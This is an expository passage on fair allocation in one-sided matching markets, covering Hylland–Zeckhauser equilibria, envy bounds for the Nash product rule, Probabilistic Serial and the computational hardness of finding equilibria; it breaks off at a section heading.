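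*One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* shows that an equilibrium may not exist even with 0/1 utilities. In its example, each agent owns one good, and only agent s wants the goods owned by agents a and b. Agent s can hold only one unit, so part of one of these goods must go to someone who doesn't want it, and its price must be zero. Suppose a's good is free. Agent a then has no money, so the goods of agents c and d, which only a wants, must be free too. That leaves c and d without money. They both want only e's good, which nobody else wants, so it must also be free. But then c and d each demand the only unit, so the market cannot clear.

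In this market, every agent is connected to every other by a chain of agents, each of whom wants something the next one owns. David Gale proved in 1976 that this condition guarantees an equilibrium in an exchange market with linear utilities and no limit on quantities. With unit demand, an equilibrium may not exist, because an agent who can hold only one unit may have no use for more money.

Echenique and colleagues repair the market by adding some artificial money from outside. They choose a number α between 0 and 1 and give each agent a budget of

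α + (1 − α) × (the value of her endowment at the market prices).

With α = 1, this is the original HZ rule with equal budgets, and with α = 0, all income comes from endowments. This "α-slack" equilibrium provably exists for every α above 0, and agents with equal endowments don't envy each other in it. An agent whose endowment is worth more than 1 receives an income slightly below its value, so she may not be able to buy it back. But for any positive tolerance, some α has an equilibrium in which no agent's utility falls more than that tolerance below the utility of her endowment.

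In the market with two swapping agents, at prices of 2 for goods a and b and 0 for the others, agents 1 and 2 have budgets of 2 − α, and agents 3 and 4 have budgets of α. Agents 1 and 2 each get a share of 1 − α/2 of the good they want, and agents 3 and 4 each get α/2. As α falls from 1 towards zero, the outcome moves from equal chances towards a complete swap.

Outside money can be important even when α is small. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, Echenique and colleagues find that prices of 6α/(1 + 2α) for A and 0 for B clear the market. As α shrinks, so do the price of A and the value of everyone's endowment. Outside money therefore makes up more than a third of each person's budget, however small α is.

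## How much envy can occur and what share each agent keeps

Tröbst and Vazirani proved that under the product rule with a disagreement point of zero, no agent values another's shares at more than twice her own in any matching market. They call such an allocation 2-envy-free. More generally, an allocation is α-envy-free if no agent values another's shares at more than α times her own.

### Why envy stops at a factor of two

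Suppose agent i values agent k's shares α times as much as her own. If the two agents exchange a small fraction ε of everything they hold, each still has one unit in total and every good is still fully allocated, so the new allocation is feasible.

If agent i values agent k's bundle at α times her own and the two exchange a fraction ε of their bundles, agent i's utility changes from w_i to (1 − ε)w_i + εαw_i, a proportional gain of ε(α − 1). Agent k gives up a fraction ε of her utility and receives goods she values at zero or more, so her proportional loss is at most ε. Under proportional fairness, the two proportional changes cannot sum to more than zero, so ε(α − 1) − ε ≤ 0 and α is at most 2. If α were 3, for example, exchanging 1% of the bundles would raise agent i's utility by 2% and lower agent k's by at most 1%. The product of their utilities would rise, so the original allocation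 could not have maximized it.

The proof ignores whatever value agent k places on the goods she receives. If r_ik is agent i's value for agent k's shares divided by her value for her own, counting both sides of the exchange gives

r_ik + r_ki ≤ 2.

Two agents therefore cannot both envy each other, and one can envy the other by a factor of two only if the other has no use for anything the first might get. This happens in the two-agent market, where agent 1 values agent 2's good twice as much as her own and agent 2 has no use for agent 1's. The ratios are 2 and 0, so no constant smaller than 2 holds for every market.

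Agent i could also make a better offer. Instead of a slice of her whole bundle, she could give up only the least valuable good that she has some chance of getting. If that good is worth b to her, the same reasoning gives

r_ik ≤ 1 + b/w_i.

The worst good an agent might get is worth b to her, which cannot be more than her average w_i, so the bound is never above 2 and is often lower. An agent who has any chance of getting a good that is worthless to her has b = 0, so she envies nobody. Envy by a factor of two requires b = w_i, which means every good she might get is worth the same to her.

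The ratio also depends on where the agent's utility scale starts. If agent 1 values the goods in the two-agent market at 1 + h and h instead of 2 and 1, the product rule gives these results:

| h | Agent 1's value for her own shares | Agent 1's value for agent 2's shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 1.11 |

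From h = 1 upwards, the ratio falls although the allocation stays the same.

The proof of the bound of two needs the disagreement point to be zero. If agent k's utility is only slightly above her disagreement utility, losing 1% of her utility could remove most of her gain, and the exchange might then lower the Nash product. With the equal share as the disagreement point, each agent gets at least the equal share, which implies only that she values no other agent's shares at more than n − 1 times her own. The bound of two also fails in markets where both sides have preferences.

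### From envy to shares

Let T be an agent's total utility for all n goods. An equal share would give her T/n, which is also the least she can get in an envy-free allocation. The agents' bundles together contain every good exactly once, so her values for all the bundles, including her own, sum to T. If her own bundle is worth w to her, the other n − 1 bundles may each be worth up to 2w under the product rule. Therefore T ≤ w + 2(n − 1)w, and

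w ≥ T/(2n − 1).

In the two-agent market, agent 1 has T = 3 and n = 2, so the bound is 1, which is exactly what she gets.

A market from Tröbst and Vazirani meets the bound for any number of agents. Suppose 100 students share 99 large rooms and one small room. One student values a large room at 2 and the small one at 1, and the other 99 value them at 1 and 0. The product rule gives the first student the small room for certain, so everyone has a utility of 1. Giving her some chance of a large room would lower the others' combined utility by as much as it raised hers, so the percentage changes would sum to zero. Her total utility for all the rooms is 2 × 99 + 1 = 199, and she gets 1/199 of it, which is 1. An equal share would have given her 1.99.

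If the numbers are reversed, there is one large room and 99 small ones. Ninety-nine students value the large room at 2 and a small room at 1, while the remaining student values them at 1 and 0. The product rule gives the large room to the remaining student.

| | 99 large rooms | 1 large room |
|---|---|---|
| Students who envy someone | 1 | 99 |
| Students whom each of them envies | 99 | 1 |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 |
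| Envious student's utility | 1 | 1 |
| Her utility from the equal share | 1.99 | 1.01 |

The largest ratio is 2 in both markets, but the losses are very different. In the first market, one student loses almost half of what an equal share would have given her. In the second, nearly everyone is envious, but each of them gives up only a 1% chance of the large room.

### How losses balance across agents

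Not every agent can fall short of the equal share. The equal share is a feasible allocation, so it can take the place of v in the inequality Σ v_i/w_i ≤ n that defines proportional fairness. If agent i's total utility is T_i, this gives

Σ (T_i/n)/w_i ≤ n.

Each term is an agent's utility from the equal share divided by her actual utility. These ratios average at most 1. They average exactly 1 in the two-agent market, where they are 1.5 and 0.5, and in both markets with 100 students.

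The ratio of an agent's equal-share utility to the utility she receives averages at most 1. An agent who gets two-thirds of her equal-share utility or less has a ratio of at least 1.5, so at most two-thirds of agents can do this badly. However, even a very large gain over the equal share lowers an agent's ratio by less than 1. In the market with one large room, the student who gets it has a utility of 1 instead of 0.01, which lowers her ratio from 1 to 0.01. This leaves room for the other 99 students' ratios to rise by only 0.01 each.

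### Bounds from prices and offsets

Before Tröbst and Vazirani's result, Panageas and colleagues had shown that every agent gets at least T/(2n), half of her equal-share utility. They used the prices p_j and offsets q_i of the product rule. No good is worth more to agent i than w_i(p_j + q_i). Adding this up over all the goods gives

T ≤ w_i(Σ p_j + n q_i).

The prices and offsets together sum to n, so the prices alone sum to at most n. Agent i's bundle costs 1 − q_i, which cannot be negative, so q_i is at most 1. The bracket is therefore at most 2n.

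This counts agent i's own offset twice. Since the prices and offsets sum to n, the prices sum to at most n − q_i, and the bracket is at most n + (n − 1)q_i. When q_i = 1, this again gives the bound T/(2n − 1). The more exact bound depends on the agent's budget at the common prices. An agent with an offset of zero has a full budget and gets at least T/n. Only an agent with no budget can fall as low as T/(2n − 1).

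Including every good in the sum can weaken the bound, because goods that the agent doesn't want add nothing to T but still add q_i to the bracket. Hosseini and Vazirani therefore add up only her m favourite goods. If these are worth S_m to her in total, she gets at least

S_m/(n + m),

and she can use whichever m gives the highest figure. Setting m = n gives the bound of Panageas and colleagues, and m = 1 gives 1/(n + 1) of the value of her favourite good.

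One example has ten agents and ten goods. One agent values the goods at 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. These values sum to 30, so an equal share, a tenth of each good, is worth 3 to her.

| m | Value of the top m goods | n + m | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 21 | 13 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 26 | 14 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| 6 | 30 | 16 | 1.88 |
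| 10 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |

The best choice is m = 5, which includes exactly the goods she wants and raises the guarantee from 1.5 to 2. If we count her own offset only once, as before, n + m becomes n + m − 1 and the guarantee rises to 30/14 ≈ 2.14.

In fact, this agent always gets at least 3. If she has any chance of getting a worthless good, she envies nobody, so she gets at least the equal share. Otherwise, every good she might get is worth at least 4 to her. The general bounds are weaker because they don't account for which goods she could be holding when her offset is positive. An agent can fall well below the equal share only if she gets goods worth something to her but much less than the average good.

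### Is a factor of two small?

Pareto optimality alone does not limit envy. If two agents each value good 1 at 1,000 and good 2 at 1, giving good 1 to either agent is Pareto-optimal, but the other then values it at 1,000 times her own good. Hosseini and Vazirani acknowledge that efficiency means little without some protection against such outcomes, since an organiser could give one agent the most desirable goods. The product rule prevents these outcomes by limiting envy, and the limit does not grow with the number of agents or the differences between their utilities.

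Any agent who risks getting a good that is worthless to her gets at least the equal share and envies nobody, so only agents who are certain to get something of value can envy others.

But a factor of two can still be a large difference. If zero utility means having no room, a student who values another's room twice as much as their own would be willing to give up their own for a 50% chance of the other's and a 50% chance of no room.

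The envy ratio means even less if zero utility does not stand for a real outcome. Suppose agent 1 reports utilities of 2 and 1 for goods 1 and 2, and gets good 2. On the equivalent scale of 1 and 0, good 2 is worth nothing to her and her envy has no finite ratio, though neither her preferences nor the allocation has changed. A guarantee of "at least half the equal share" also depends on where zero is set.

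Choosing in random order has stronger guarantees than the product rule. Connor and colleagues' limit on envy under that procedure is √2, about 1.41. It also gives every agent at least the equal share, because she is equally likely to have each place in the queue, and in k-th place she gets a good she values at least as much as her k-th favourite. However, it can miss allocations that every agent would prefer. The case for the product rule must therefore rest on its having both a limit on envy and Pareto optimality.

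The HZ rule is Pareto optimal and envy-free, so an organiser would accept the factor of two in envy for some other reason, such as ease of computation. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* shows that some envy-free allocation comes within a factor of about 1.44 of the largest possible geometric mean of utilities, so an organiser who insists on envy-freeness need not give up much of that mean.

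The limit guards against extreme unfairness, provided that zero utility has a real meaning. It is a poor substitute for envy-freeness when students compare rooms that differ in value by less than a factor of two, as most rooms in a dormitory probably do.

### Whole goods without a lottery

Sometimes an organiser has to hand out whole goods without a lottery, for example when heirs divide the contents of a house. If agents may receive any number of goods, the product rule has a fairness guarantee that does not involve a factor of two. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if, whenever agent i envies agent k, removing some single good from agent k's bundle would end the envy. In 2019, Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the product rule always produces such an allocation when an agent's utility for a bundle is the sum of her utilities for the goods in it. (If every allocation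 leaves somebody with zero utility, the rule needs an extra condition for choosing among them.)

To see why, suppose agent i envies agent k. Among the goods in agent k's bundle that agent i wants, take the good g that agent k values least relative to agent i's value for it. Let B be agent i's value for agent k's whole bundle. By the choice of g, it makes up no larger a fraction of agent k's utility than of B:

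u_kg/w_k ≤ u_ig/B.

Giving g to agent i would multiply her utility by 1 + u_ig/w_i and agent k's by 1 − u_kg/w_k. The product is already as large as possible, so this cannot increase it, which means that

u_kg/w_k ≥ u_ig/(w_i + u_ig).

Together the two inequalities give B ≤ w_i + u_ig. Agent i therefore values agent k's bundle without g at B − u_ig, which is at most w_i, the value of her own bundle.

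The guarantee of envy-freeness up to one good is trivial when every agent must receive exactly one good, because removing the only good in a bundle always ends the envy. Its proof also doesn't apply, because it moves a good from one agent to another without moving one back, which would leave one agent with two goods and the other with none.

### Why only the product rule has this guarantee

Many other rules also maximise some function of the agents' utilities, such as their sum, and economists call all such rules welfarist. Sheung Man Yuen and Warut Suksompong proved in 2023 that the product rule is the only welfarist rule that always achieves envy-freeness up to one good. Their result left open whether another might provide a slightly weaker guarantee, such as envy-freeness up to two goods or up to ten.

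*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) considers rules that maximise a continuous function that rises with every agent's utility. It shows that, for any number of agents n and any number k, only the product rule guarantees that each agent could reach 1/n of her utility for all the goods by adding at most k goods from other agents' bundles. Envy-freeness up to k goods is a stricter requirement, so the product rule is also the only one of these rules that can guarantee it.

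The proof uses markets where all goods are identical. Given any positive target utilities x_1, …, x_n, the market has nL goods, and agent i values each at x_i/L. Then 1/n of her value for all the goods is x_i, which equals the value of L goods, so she must get at least L − k goods to meet the requirement. When L is very large compared with k, every agent must get almost exactly L goods, and the agents' utilities approach x_1, …, x_n.

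The other possible divisions of the goods give utilities y_1, …, y_n that satisfy, in the limit, Σ y_i/x_i = n. Since the rule selects x, its function f must give x at least as high a score as any such y. This is close to the condition for proportional fairness, and it determines f almost completely. If one agent's utility rises by a tiny percentage and another's falls by the same percentage, the ratios still sum to n, so f cannot increase. Many such steps multiply one utility by some number and divide the other by it, still without increasing f. Reversing the steps shows that f cannot have decreased either. Therefore f gives the same score to all sets of positive utilities with the same product.

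This result need not hold for a rule that only has to work for some markets. Celine and colleagues mention the maximum harmonic welfare rule, which achieves envy-freeness up to one good whenever all utilities are whole numbers, and which can produce a higher total utility than the product rule.

The uniqueness result doesn't help an organiser choose between the product and HZ rules in a matching market, because its proof depends on agents holding different numbers of goods. If the goods were identical and everyone had to receive the same number, each agent's utility would be the same in every allocation, so all rules would give the same utilities. As L grows, the market in the proof also resembles more closely a linear Fisher market with a single divisible good, where the product rule and equal budgets both give an equal split.

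### Bundles of equal size

In *Fairness Under Equal-Sized Bundles*, Mancho, Markakis and Protopapas (2025) study what remains of the guarantee when each agent must receive exactly k whole goods, as when a hospital gives every doctor the same number of shifts. Removing a good would leave a bundle of the wrong size, so they compare bundles after a swap, following a 2024 proposal by Bogomolnaia and colleagues. An allocation is envy-free up to one flip if any agent i who envies another agent j could eliminate that envy by swapping one of her goods for a more valuable one from j's bundle.

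With two goods each, every allocation meets this requirement, because an envious agent can exchange her worse good for the other agent's better one, leaving her with the better good from each original bundle. With larger bundles, the product rule may fail the requirement, but Mancho and colleagues prove that there is always a one-for-one exchange after which the envious agent values her own bundle at least half as much as the other agent's.

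The proof is similar to the one for lotteries, which uses a small swap, but here the agents have to exchange whole goods. It pairs each good in agent i's bundle with one in agent j's and considers only the pairs where agent i would gain from an exchange. Her gains from these exchanges sum to at least the difference between her values for the two bundles, and agent j's losses sum to at most her whole utility, so in at least one pair agent i's gain is large relative to agent j's loss. If agent i valued the other bundle at more than twice her own plus her largest gain from a single exchange, exchanging that pair would increase the product of utilities. The bound is therefore the lottery's factor of two plus an allowance for one exchange.

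The example that shows the bound is tight is made of k copies of the two-agent market. Of the 2k goods, one agent values the first k at 2 each and the rest at 1 each, while the other agent wants only the first k. The product rule gives all of these to the agent who wants nothing else. The first agent has a utility of k and values the other bundle at 2k. The best flip changes these values to k + 1 and 2k − 1:

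| Goods per agent | Own bundle after the flip | Other bundle after the flip | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 11 | 19 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 101 | 199 | 0.51 |

The fraction approaches one half because a single flip matters less in a larger bundle. Giving the agents equal total utilities does not help. If the second agent values each of the first k goods at 3, both agents have a total of 3k and the allocation stays the same.

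Other constraints also weaken the original guarantee of envy-freeness up to one good. Mancho and colleagues cite results showing that the product rule achieves half of this guarantee under matroid constraints, a broad class of limits on bundles, and a quarter when each agent's bundle must fit within a budget.

The product rule does better than two other Pareto-optimal rules. One maximises total utility, and the other raises the worst-off agent's utility as far as possible, then the next worst-off agent's. Under either rule, the fraction after a flip can be on the order of 1/k, which is a weak guarantee because every allocation achieves at least 1/k. Letting agents take turns picking goods fully satisfies the flip requirement, but it can miss exchanges that would make everyone better off. As with lotteries, the product rule is Pareto optimal but weakens the guarantee by a factor of two. This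 loss disappears when agents value every good at either 1 or 0.

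## Maximising the product among envy-free allocations only

An organiser who refuses to accept envy can still use the product of utilities to choose among the allocations that cause none. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* studies this compromise. The organiser solves the same convex program as under the product rule, maximising the sum of the logarithms of the agents' utilities, but adds one condition for every pair of agents i and k:

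Σ_j u_ij x_ij ≥ Σ_j u_ij x_kj.

The left side is agent i's value for her own shares, and the right side is her value for agent k's. Both sides are linear in the shares because the utilities are constants. The average of two envy-free allocations is therefore envy-free, so the program stays convex and standard methods still solve it in polynomial time. It always has a solution, because the equal share meets every condition.

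In the two-agent market, t = 1/2 is the only envy-free allocation, so the program must choose it. The utilities are then 1.5 and 0.5, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is √0.75 ≈ 0.87, compared with 1 under the product rule.

The organiser could also tolerate limited envy. Multiplying the left side of each new condition by a number α between 1 and 2 permits envy up to a factor of α and keeps the condition linear. With α = 1.5, the solution in the two-agent market is t = 0.2, and the geometric mean rises to 0.98. With α = 2, the conditions have no effect, because envy under the product rule never exceeds a factor of 2.

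### How much of the product survives

For n agents, Nash welfare is the geometric mean, or the nth root of the product. The paper proves that the maximum Nash welfare in any market is at most e^(1/e) ≈ 1.44 times that of the program's solution. Requiring envy-freeness therefore reduces the maximum Nash welfare by at most about 31%, however many agents there are.

The proof uses an HZ equilibrium but doesn't require computing one. An HZ equilibrium is envy-free, so it satisfies all the program's constraints, and the program's solution has at least as large a product. It is therefore enough to show that the equilibrium has a large product.

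Take an equilibrium with at least one free good, in which agent i has utility w_i. Suppose another allocation gives her utility v_i from a bundle that costs c_i at the equilibrium prices. If c_i is at most 1, she could have bought that bundle, so v_i is at most w_i. If c_i is more than 1, she could have bought a fraction 1/c_i of it and made up the rest of her unit with the free good. That would have given her utility of at least v_i/c_i, so v_i/w_i is at most c_i.

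Only agents whose new bundles cost more than 1 can gain. Let a be the fraction of agents in this group. All n new bundles together cost at most n, so those in the group cost at most 1/a on average. For a given average, a product is largest when all its factors are equal, so the product of the group's ratios v_i/w_i is at most (1/a)^(an). Taking the nth root shows that the geometric mean can rise by a factor of at most (1/a)^a:

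| Fraction of agents who could gain | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 |
| 0.37 | 1.44 |
| 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.24 |

If few agents gain, their gains have little effect on the mean, and if many gain, their average gain can't be large. The factor peaks at a = 1/e ≈ 0.37, where it equals e^(1/e).

A larger version of the two-agent market shows that no smaller constant would work. Suppose 100 students share 37 large rooms and 63 small ones. Thirty-seven students value a large room at 1 and a small one at 0, and the other 63 value a large room at 1.01 and a small one at 1. The product rule gives the large rooms to the first group, and everyone has a utility of 1. But every student prefers a large room, so a student with a lower chance of getting one envies those with a higher chance. The only envy-free outcome gives each student a 37% chance of a large room.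 The first group's utility falls to 0.37, the second group's rises to about 1.004, and the geometric mean falls to 0.69. In larger markets, the ratio of the two geometric means approaches e^(1/e) as the first group's share of the students approaches 1/e and the second group's preference for large rooms shrinks.

The HZ rule produces the same equal chances, since the 63 students have no other use for their money.

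### What this guarantees about efficiency

The paper also expresses the result as approximate Pareto efficiency, using a definition that Immorlica and colleagues introduced. An allocation is γ-Pareto efficient if no other allocation gives every agent at least γ times her current utility and at least one agent more. An allocation that did so would raise the geometric mean of utilities by more than a factor of γ. No allocation can raise the geometric mean of the program's solution by more than a factor of e^(1/e), so the solution is e^(1/e)-Pareto efficient.

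This is a weak form of efficiency. No other allocation would make everyone 45% better off, but one might still make everyone 20% better off, or double a single agent's utility without making the others worse off.

However, an allocation can have a low geometric mean without being wasteful. In the market with 37 large rooms, one student's chance of a large room can rise only if another's falls, so every allocation is exactly Pareto-optimal. The 31% loss in that market comes entirely from giving everyone the same chance.

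### How avoiding envy can block a useful trade

The program's solution is Pareto-optimal among envy-free allocations, but an allocation that causes envy may be better for some agents and worse for none. This happens in the following market:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The program gives everyone a 1/3 chance of good a. Agent 1 also has a 2/3 chance of good c, while agents 2 and 3 each have a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c. Agents 2 and 3 would each gain 0.02 if agent 2 gave agent 3 a 10% chance of b in exchange for a 6% chance of a and a 4% chance of c. But agent 1 is indifferent between her own shares and agent 2's current ones, and she would value agent 2's new shares 0.06 more. The program rules out the trade because it would make her envy agent 2, even though her own shares would stay the same.

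The three rules give these results:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Geometric mean | Envy-free | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.59 | No | Yes |
| Product among envy-free allocations | 1.33 | 1.17 | 2 | 1.46 | Yes | No |
| HZ rule | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.44 | Yes | Yes |

At HZ prices of 2, 1 and 0, agents 1 and 2 each buy half of a and half of c, and agent 3 buys b. This allocation is feasible for the program, but the program's solution has a slightly larger product.

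The compromise removes the envy that an arbitrary zero point can cause, but the outcome still depends on where agent 1's utility scale starts. If she reports the equivalent values of 1, 0 and 0, the HZ allocation has the largest product of all allocations, and all three rules choose it. Adding a constant to an agent's utilities does not change whom she envies, but it can change which envy-free allocation has the largest product.

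Tröbst and Vazirani show that there is always an envy-free and Pareto-optimal allocation that maximises a weighted sum of utilities over the envy-free allocations, but suitable weights are hard to find. The logarithms in the program effectively give each agent a weight of 1/w_i at the solution, and these weights may not be suitable. No rule for choosing the zero points can be expected to produce suitable weights in every market, because finding an allocation that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal is PPAD-complete.

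### How far apart the HZ and product rules are

The proof also shows that every HZ equilibrium has at least 69% of the largest possible geometric mean of utilities, which the product rule attains. The program's solution has a geometric mean between those of the equilibrium and the product rule. Garg and colleagues proved the same bound earlier for Fisher markets with concave utilities, in which extra units of a good add no more utility than earlier ones.

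This closeness holds only on average, and one agent's utility can differ greatly between the rules. In the earlier market with one large room and 99 small ones, the student who gets the large room under the product rule has a 1% chance of it under the HZ rule. Her utility is therefore 0.01 instead of 1, although the geometric mean is less than 4% lower. An agent's utility can also differ greatly between equilibria of the same market. Garg and colleagues describe a Fisher market with n agents in which one agent's utility is n times as high in one equilibrium as in another.

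They also prove that, for a broad class of utilities, the product rule gives every agent at least half the utility she would get in any equilibrium. They leave open whether this guarantee holds in matching markets, which fall outside that class.

### What rankings alone can achieve

Probabilistic Serial, the rule under which agents eat their favourite goods, is also envy-free and uses only agents' rankings. In the three-agent market above, it produces the same allocation as the program if agent 1 ranks c above b. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's market with three jobs, its geometric mean is only about 43, while the program produces the HZ allocation, with a geometric mean of about 58.

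*Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* proves that, with n agents, the largest geometric mean is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times that of Probabilistic Serial. This sum is at most ln n + 1. It is 1.5 for two agents, 2.9 for ten and 5.2 for 100, so the guarantee weakens as the market grows.

The proof uses a lower bound on when each good runs out. The agents together eat n goods per unit of time, so the t-th good to run out lasts at least until time t/n. Until then, each agent eats only goods she likes at least as much as that one. If that good is worth u to her, her final utility is at least u × t/n, so a full unit of the good is worth at most n/t times her final utility. Any other allocation contains only one unit of each good, so the ratios of the agents' utilities in that allocation to their utilities from eating sum to at most n(1 + 1/2 + …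 + 1/n). The average ratio is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and the geometric mean of the ratios cannot exceed their average.

This bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. In the markets of Immorlica and colleagues, Probabilistic Serial gives everyone an equal share, but another allocation would improve every agent's utility by a factor that grows as log n.

Inefficiency can also arise when utilities are evenly spaced. Becker and colleagues describe four agents who each value their first to fourth choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three rank the goods a, b, c, d, and the fourth ranks them b, a, c, d. Probabilistic Serial gives the fourth agent a utility of 1.75. She could get 1.875, without making the others worse off, by trading her chance of c for larger chances of b and d. Becker and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Wonki Jo Cho and Battal Doğan that implies Probabilistic Serial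 is efficient when utilities fall steeply at the top or the bottom of the ranking.

Becker and colleagues also judge the rule without assuming expected utility. They suppose that an agent prefers one lottery to another if, when she draws a good from each, the first is more likely to give her the better one. In simulations by Morawski, every agent preferred some other lottery to the Probabilistic Serial outcome in this sense in over a quarter of markets with four agents and over 90% of those with seven. Becker and colleagues' 2026 extension of the HZ rule uses the same rankings and is both efficient and envy-free by this standard. An organiser who has only rankings can therefore avoid this inefficiency, but the result doesn't guarantee anything about expected utilities.

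Probabilistic Serial is much less efficient when the organiser has to assign chores. Suppose 100 people must each do one of 100 chores, and everyone ranks the chores the same way. Half of them seriously mind only the worst chore, and the other half seriously mind the worst 51. Because the rankings are identical, Probabilistic Serial gives everyone an equal chance of each chore, so each person in the second group has a 51% chance of a chore they seriously mind. If the first group took the 50 chores that only the second group minds, this chance would fall to 2%, and the first group would be better off too. The paper proves that with n people and n chores, all at least slightly unpleasant, no other allocation can reduce everyone's burden by more than a factor of n, and it gives examples where the reduction is a factor of n/4.

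### The question of relaxed efficiency

Tröbst and Vazirani asked whether a polynomial-time method could find an envy-free lottery that satisfies some relaxed form of Pareto optimality. The program does this with an approximation factor that does not grow with the market, whereas the equal share gives only a factor of n and Probabilistic Serial a factor of about ln n. The result also holds for some markets with limits on which goods the organiser can hand out together, such as a department with ten vacant posts but money to fill only six. The proof applies the HZ argument to a market that has exactly the quantity of each good that the product rule would use.

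The method requires utilities to be linear in the shares. With other concave utilities, the average of two envy-free allocations may cause envy, so the program may not be convex. For Fisher markets with such utilities, the paper gives a different algorithm, which starts from the product rule's allocation and lets agents exchange pieces of it for leftover pieces they prefer. It then gives what remains to agents whom nobody envies. The resulting allocation has almost no envy, and its geometric mean of utilities is about half the maximum. The last step fails in a matching market because an agent whom nobody envies may already have her full unit.

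The theorem leaves open whether a fast method could guarantee a factor below 1.44 for Pareto efficiency. The market with 37 large rooms shows only that the bound on the geometric mean cannot be improved, because nothing is wasted in that market. Tröbst and Vazirani also asked whether a fast method could keep exact Pareto optimality while limiting envy to a factor below 2. Tightening the program's envy conditions does not achieve this, because any limit below 2 can rule out trades that help some agents and harm none.

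## How hard each rule is to compute

In practice, the main argument for the product rule is that a computer can reliably find its allocation. There is strong evidence that no fast method works in every market for finding an allocation that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free, whether through HZ prices or otherwise.

### Equilibria with irrational prices

Vazirani and Yannakakis give a market with four agents in which no set of fractions describes an HZ equilibrium exactly. Shifting and rescaling their utilities to avoid negative numbers, which does not affect the equilibrium, gives this table:

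| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

If the lowest price is zero, the equilibrium prices are 0, (23 − √17)/32 ≈ 0.59, (9 + √17)/8 ≈ 1.64 and (69 − 3√17)/32 ≈ 1.77. (An early version of the paper lists a second equilibrium, but it would require agent 2 to hold about −0.1 of good 2.)

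An organiser only needs approximate shares, and in this market rounding does no harm. Rounding every share to the nearest 5% gives:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Agent 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Agent 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

No agent envies another. Agent 1 comes closest, since she values her own shares at 4.75 and agent 2's at 4.65. The allocation is also Pareto-optimal, because the equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and any allocation that uses only the same cells of the table has the same weighted sum. Tröbst and Vazirani prove that when all utilities are rational numbers, every market has an envy-free, Pareto-optimal allocation with rational shares.

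### Why approximate prices are also hard to find

Chen and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate HZ equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution that an algorithm can reach by following a path through a network from a known starting point, but the path may be exponentially long. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, but most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

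In an approximate equilibrium, agents may overspend slightly and get slightly less than their best affordable bundle. With utilities between 0 and 1, the theorem covers errors of 1/n^c for any positive constant c, but not a fixed error, such as 1% regardless of market size.

The proof uses prices to represent the variables of another hard problem, called a threshold game, in which each node of a network has a number between 0 and 1. The number must be 1 if the numbers feeding into the node sum to clearly less than 1/2, and 0 if they sum to clearly more. Chen and colleagues represent each node with a small market in which two agents agree that one good is worth much more than the other.

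Suppose both agents value the better good at 1 and the worse good at 1/9, and a third good, worthless to them, is free elsewhere. The worse good can have any price p from 0 to 0.2, with the better one at 2 − p. At all these prices, each agent can afford half of each of the first two goods, for a utility of 5/9, and cannot do better by combining the better good with the free one. The price p can therefore store a number. Other agents, who buy goods from two of these small markets, link the stored numbers as the game requires.

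No agent in the construction has more than four different utility values, and the paper left the case of three values open in 2021. It also proved that choosing among equilibria by total utility can be hard, because it is NP-hard to distinguish a market where some equilibrium has a total utility of at least w from one where every equilibrium has at most about 99.4% of w.

### Markets where HZ prices are easy to find

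Vazirani and Yannakakis give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an exact equilibrium when each agent has only two utility values. It first sets aside agents who can all get a full unit of goods they like. It then prices the remaining contested goods at 1 and raises these prices together. When the total price of a group of goods equals the number of agents who want them, those agents have just enough money to buy the group, so the algorithm freezes its prices and continues with the rest.

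In the earlier market where agents 1 to 5 like {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b} and {b}, the price of a freezes at 2, because two agents want it. Agents 1 and 2 then spend all their money on a, and the price of b rises to 3, the amount of money the other three have. There are at most n freezes, because with two values the algorithm never has to unfreeze a good. With more than two values it might have to, since an agent could start to want a frozen good as other prices rise.

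Chen and colleagues also cite polynomial-time algorithms for markets with a fixed number of goods, each of which may have many units. A dormitory with hundreds of rooms but only three room types is such a market. However, the running time of these algorithms grows very quickly with the number of types.

### Avoiding prices does not help

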